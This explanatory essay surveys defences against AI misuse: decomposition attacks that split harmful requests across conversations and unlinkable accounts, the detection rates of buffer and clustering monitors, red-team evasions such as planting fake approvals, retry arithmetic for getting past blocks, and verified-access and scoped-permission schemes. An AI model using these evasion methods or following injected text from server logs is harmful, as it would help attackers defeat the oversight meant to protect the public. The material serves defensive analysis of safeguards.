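A company can keep a record of an account's earlier requests and compare accounts. Both methods catch misuse that a review of one trajectory misses, but they work poorly against someone who uses accounts the company can't link to each other. In that case, the company can't tell from the requests alone whether one person is collecting all the answers, so it needs other evidence of who its users are and what they are allowed to do.

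### A record of one user's requests

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who spread a harmful question over separate conversations. The test needed questions that a weak model can't answer and a strong one refuses to answer. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, to make them more harmful. They kept a question if three strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused it, and weak open models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity.

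The study measures misuse by the share of questions the attacker answers correctly. "Uplift" is the gain over a weak model working alone:

$$\text{uplift} = r_{\text{attack}} - r_{\text{weak}}$$

In the attack, the weak model Qwen2.5-7B writes harmless-looking sub-questions, a strong model answers them, and Qwen works out the final answer. The last column below shows results after the researchers trained Qwen to write better sub-questions. All figures are for the biology questions.

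| Strong model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with the best jailbreak | Correct with the divided question |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

Splitting the question into sub-questions helped most against GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. But Qwen scored about 30% when it answered its own sub-questions, so GPT-5's answers added only about 20 points. A stronger open model, Qwen3-235B, scored 73% with or without GPT-5's help. How much an attacker gains therefore depends on how far open models are behind models like GPT-5.

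The researchers measured detectability by having classifiers distinguish sub-questions for the harmful questions from sub-questions for the original WMDP questions, which strong models answer freely. They report how often a classifier scored a harmful item above a harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. Llama Guard 3 scored 60% on sub-questions and 71% on jailbreaks. Training it on a fifth of the test material raised these figures to 76% and 89%.

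A safeguard can judge a window of a user's latest requests together. An attacker can defeat this by sending enough harmless requests to push the harmful ones out of the window. An agent can also push earlier requests out by accident, just by making many calls. The shop owner's security check makes 52 calls, so a window of 30 wouldn't hold one full run.

The researchers' buffer instead keeps the 30 requests with the highest harm scores, however old they are, and a model reads them together. This raised the detection score from 71% to 86% for Llama 3 70B, but only from 76% to 79% for the specially trained Llama Guard.

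The buffer still produced many false alarms. When one in 100 of an attacker's requests was harmful and the threshold caught 90% of the harm, 13% of the buffer's flags were correct, compared with 1.5% when the classifier judged requests one at a time. Flags with that error rate can justify a closer look but hardly a ban. The harmless requests in this test were also about hazardous subjects, so most real customers should be easier to clear, but real attackers are probably much rarer, which would make a larger share of flags wrong.

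### Comparing accounts

The buffer assumes that the company can trace all the requests to one user. In 2026, Brown and colleagues built an attack that breaks this assumption. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, gave narrow, ordinary-looking engineering jobs to GPT-5.2 subagents in separate accounts. The open model solved none of a set of hard hacking exercises alone, but 37% to 40% with these subagents. At modest false-positive rates, a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught about a fifth of these attacks, but nearly all attacks that divided the task within a single conversation.

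The researchers also built a monitor that compares accounts while the agents are working. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from any user. The monitor keeps the most suspicious requests in each group. When a new request is suspicious enough, or the requests kept in its group are suspicious enough together, a language model reads the collected evidence and decides whether to refuse the new request. About 99% of requests skip this last step and are barely delayed.

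When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones 100 to 1, the new monitor caught 66% of attacks and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, with each refusing something in 1.5% of harmless conversations. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, that rate means refusals in about 400 harmless conversations. Real traffic contains a much smaller share of misuse than this stream, and the new monitor's advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew.

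Six testers then attacked the monitor for two months, knowing fully how it worked. They could split an attack between clusters by renaming files, so the researchers had the monitor search several related clusters at once. Some testers planted fake approvals and classifier results in their requests to fool the language model, but the monitor caught 82% of those sessions. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same prompt under new user names.

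*TwinGate* describes another monitor, designed for traffic with no account information, that compares requests by their apparent purpose. A later paper with the same lead author, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, proves that such methods have a limit.

Suppose three new accounts each request one part of a hacking tool. They could belong to one attacker or to three strangers with honest projects. If the requests, their timing and the account details are the same in both cases, no monitor can tell the cases apart, however well it analyzes the requests.

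The study tested this with 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. An ideal monitor that knew exactly what each request provided could stop every attack if attackers had only one try. To do so, it had to refuse 17.5% of honest users' requests for those parts when these users, like the attackers, had new accounts, but only 0.8% when they had familiar accounts, because a new account was then itself suspicious.

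Retries removed most of that advantage. With familiar honest accounts, attackers succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts per part and 92% with sixteen. For an attack that needs $k$ parts, each with a chance $r$ of getting through per attempt, the chance of getting every part within $R$ attempts is

$$\left[1-(1-r)^R\right]^k$$

if attempts are independent. When a safeguard blocks half of all requests for each of four parts, an attacker succeeds 6% of the time with one attempt per part and 88% with five. Each block also tells the attacker which version to change, while the company doesn't learn whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user.

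In the main test, no practical defense stopped more than about 3% of attacks while staying within the study's limits on false positives. One of them, an adaptation of the 2026 clustering monitor, blocked almost nothing at the permitted settings. At the settings where TwinGate allowed most requests for the same parts, it blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated requests.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. The 2026 monitor had to pick attacks out of ordinary coding and web conversations, while this study included at least ten harmless counterparts for every part of an attack. Clustering can find similar requests, which helps when few honest people want the same thing, but it can't establish that the same person receives the answers.

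### Bans, shared accounts and missing records

Companies act on accounts as well. For example, Anthropic banned accounts it linked to the 2025 espionage campaign. The 2025 study by Brown and colleagues discusses an OpenAI report on fraudulent job applicants, who used a model separately for each step, such as writing cover letters and interview answers. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development".

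A ban doesn't undo what an agent has already done, and the attacker can open another account. But opening new accounts repeatedly takes effort, and each one may require a different means of payment or verification. A sudden series of new accounts can also attract attention.

An account may also represent many people. If a software company serves 10,000 customers through one key, the 30 most suspicious requests on that key may come from 30 honest strangers but look like the work of one dangerous person when viewed together. Banning the key would cut off all 10,000 customers. Resold access causes the same confusion, except that the reseller has good reason to hide who the customers are. Identifiers for individual end users would help, but a dishonest business could invent them.

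Some records are missing because customers have good reasons not to share them, such as protecting trade secrets or patients' data. Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would store the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Until that is available, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without any data retention. A safeguard can still check their requests as they arrive, but later investigators have much less data to examine.

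No company has all the records when an attacker uses several providers or runs an open model privately. Companies could exchange warnings about suspicious accounts, but this can't recover the requests sent to a privately run model. It would also expose honest customers' data to more organizations and could spread a mistaken ban from one company to the next.

### Verified access

Before high-risk work begins, verified-access programs try to establish who will do it and with what authorization. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers with looser cyber safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

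| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals on paid plans | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure and research on the most severe techniques | Organizations, for up to 25 users | None |

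Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also provide registration details and confirm that they have certain security controls. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access has to document its security program and its testers' experience. It also has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain prohibited in every tier.

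Defense Access covers the kind of log analysis that Hugging Face needed after its break-in. But Hugging Face's agents finished that analysis in hours, so even a two-day wait would be long for a company that applies after an attack.

The ceramics shop would have more trouble. The login subagent's penetration testing requires Red Team Access, and the owner can't apply for that as an individual. Registering the shop as an organization probably wouldn't help, since it has no testing team. She could hire a testing firm, but the firm would need separate approval to use the program for customers. A small business may therefore be unable to get access even if it is honest about who it is.

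Biology has similar programs. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers life-science professionals Claude models with looser biology safeguards, and Anthropic says it developed this access with the US government. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers. For cybersecurity, OpenAI has Trusted Access for Cyber. Someone who enrolled in it describes it in a bubbles.town post as similar to Anthropic's program.

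Permission is harder to define in biology. A server's owner can consent to an attack on it, but nobody can give that kind of consent for a pathogen. A university can confirm that someone works in its laboratory, but that doesn't establish the purpose of a particular experiment. Professional expertise doesn't rule out misuse either, as with the scientists Anthropic blocked in September.

The application process also drives some people away. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He objected to the wait, the ID check and the data retention, and finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open model.

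He is partly wrong about retention, because organizations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work. But his main complaint is reasonable. He had to either wait several days or use a different model for a one-line repair, and nothing he typed could have proved the product was his.

### How permission could reach a subagent

An orchestrator can write "the owner has authorized this test" whether or not it is true, so a safeguard shouldn't accept such text as proof. Testers tried fake approvals on the clustering monitor, for example.

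Anthropic avoids this problem by attaching approval to something outside the conversation. Depending on the product, an administrator assigns the approval to a workspace, a role or a cloud account. Calls that a subagent makes with credentials for that workspace, role or account should then get the looser safeguards, even if the orchestrator doesn't mention permission. This would spare an approved testing firm many of the blocks caused by missing context.

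It also makes stolen credentials more valuable. Anthropic currently requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys every seven days, and it will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access on December 15, 2026. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the platform it runs on and receives a short-lived credential instead of storing a permanent key.

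But this kind of approval establishes only which organization is making the call, not whether that organization may attack a particular server. In an approved workspace, the log subagent would get the same looser safeguards as the login subagent, even though it only needs to read files. If an attacker's text in the server records took over the log subagent, the attacker would benefit from the looser safeguards too.

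*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* lists scoped authorization, which limits permission to particular actions, among the possible remedies. A hypothetical version for the web shop could work like this:

1. The owner proves that she controls the staging server by placing a secret code on it.
2. A verification service signs a permission that names her account, the server, the allowed tests and an expiry time.
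3. The orchestrator obtains a narrower permission for the login subagent, covering only the login pages for the next two hours. It can't add servers or tests.
4. The harness attaches this permission to the subagent's calls in a separate field, so text written by an agent can't change it.
5. The safeguard checks the signature and compares each command with the permission before allowing it.

The log subagent would receive no permission to attack anything. If the records contained instructions for it to break into another server, the safeguard could block the command even though the owner's account was approved for some testing.

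This design has weaknesses too. An attacker who has already broken into the server could place the code there, because control of a machine doesn't prove ownership. The safeguard also checks a command's text, while the customer's harness controls where the command goes, so a dishonest customer could make the name "staging" point to someone else's machine. To prevent that, the verification service or the model's developer would have to control the network connection as well.

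Scoped permission could let honest testers do more and make unauthorized break-ins easier to block, but an attacker can avoid the check by dividing a task into parts that don't require permission. The testers who divided an exploit into permitted requests to Fable 5.1, for example, never had to claim that they owned the target.

### Privacy, access and detection

Collecting more information is easiest to justify when one successful attack could kill many people. An attacker who can make unlimited accounts gets unlimited attempts. If every account requires a verified identity, twenty attempts may require twenty stolen or borrowed identities. This won't stop a government, but it could stop many attackers with less money and patience.

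Longer records help for a similar reason. With 30 days of data, an investigator can connect sessions that looked harmless at the time. Someone who spaces the parts of a task over several months could still avoid detection, so there will always be an argument for keeping the data a little longer.

But nearly everyone in the records is innocent, and comparing accounts means keeping their work and searching it for links to strangers. It can also lead to a refusal the user can't understand, because part of the evidence came from someone else's conversations. Appealing is difficult when the company can't disclose that evidence without exposing another customer.

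Identity checks create another collection of sensitive data. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to collect the documents and selfies. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that Persona holds the images and that Anthropic doesn't copy them to its own systems. Anthropic can view them when necessary, for instance during an appeal, according to the same page. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* reported that users have criticized Persona's retention policies and its ties to the investor Peter Thiel.

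Some people also can't get access however much they disclose. The October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that eligibility depends partly on an organization's legal environment and on the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are sensible concerns about where a powerful tool might end up, but they mean that a competent defender may have to protect a hospital with a weaker model because of the country it works in.

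Privacy-preserving credentials could reduce the conflict. A trusted organization would check a person's identity once, and the person could then prove to an AI company that they hold one valid credential without revealing their name. If the credential produced the same anonymous identifier each time, the company could limit that person's attempts and connect their sessions. But someone would still have to issue the credentials fairly, and a criminal could buy one.

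A company can also ask less of users for lower-risk work. Anthropic doesn't require its cyber program for ordinary code review or for patching known flaws, and more work could be exempted as open models become able to do it. The engineer with the one-line fix argued that criminals don't need approval because they can use models without safeguards. He was right about his repair, since an open model did all of it. The argument is much weaker for an attack that only the most capable closed models can carry out, because an applicant who is refused has no alternative.
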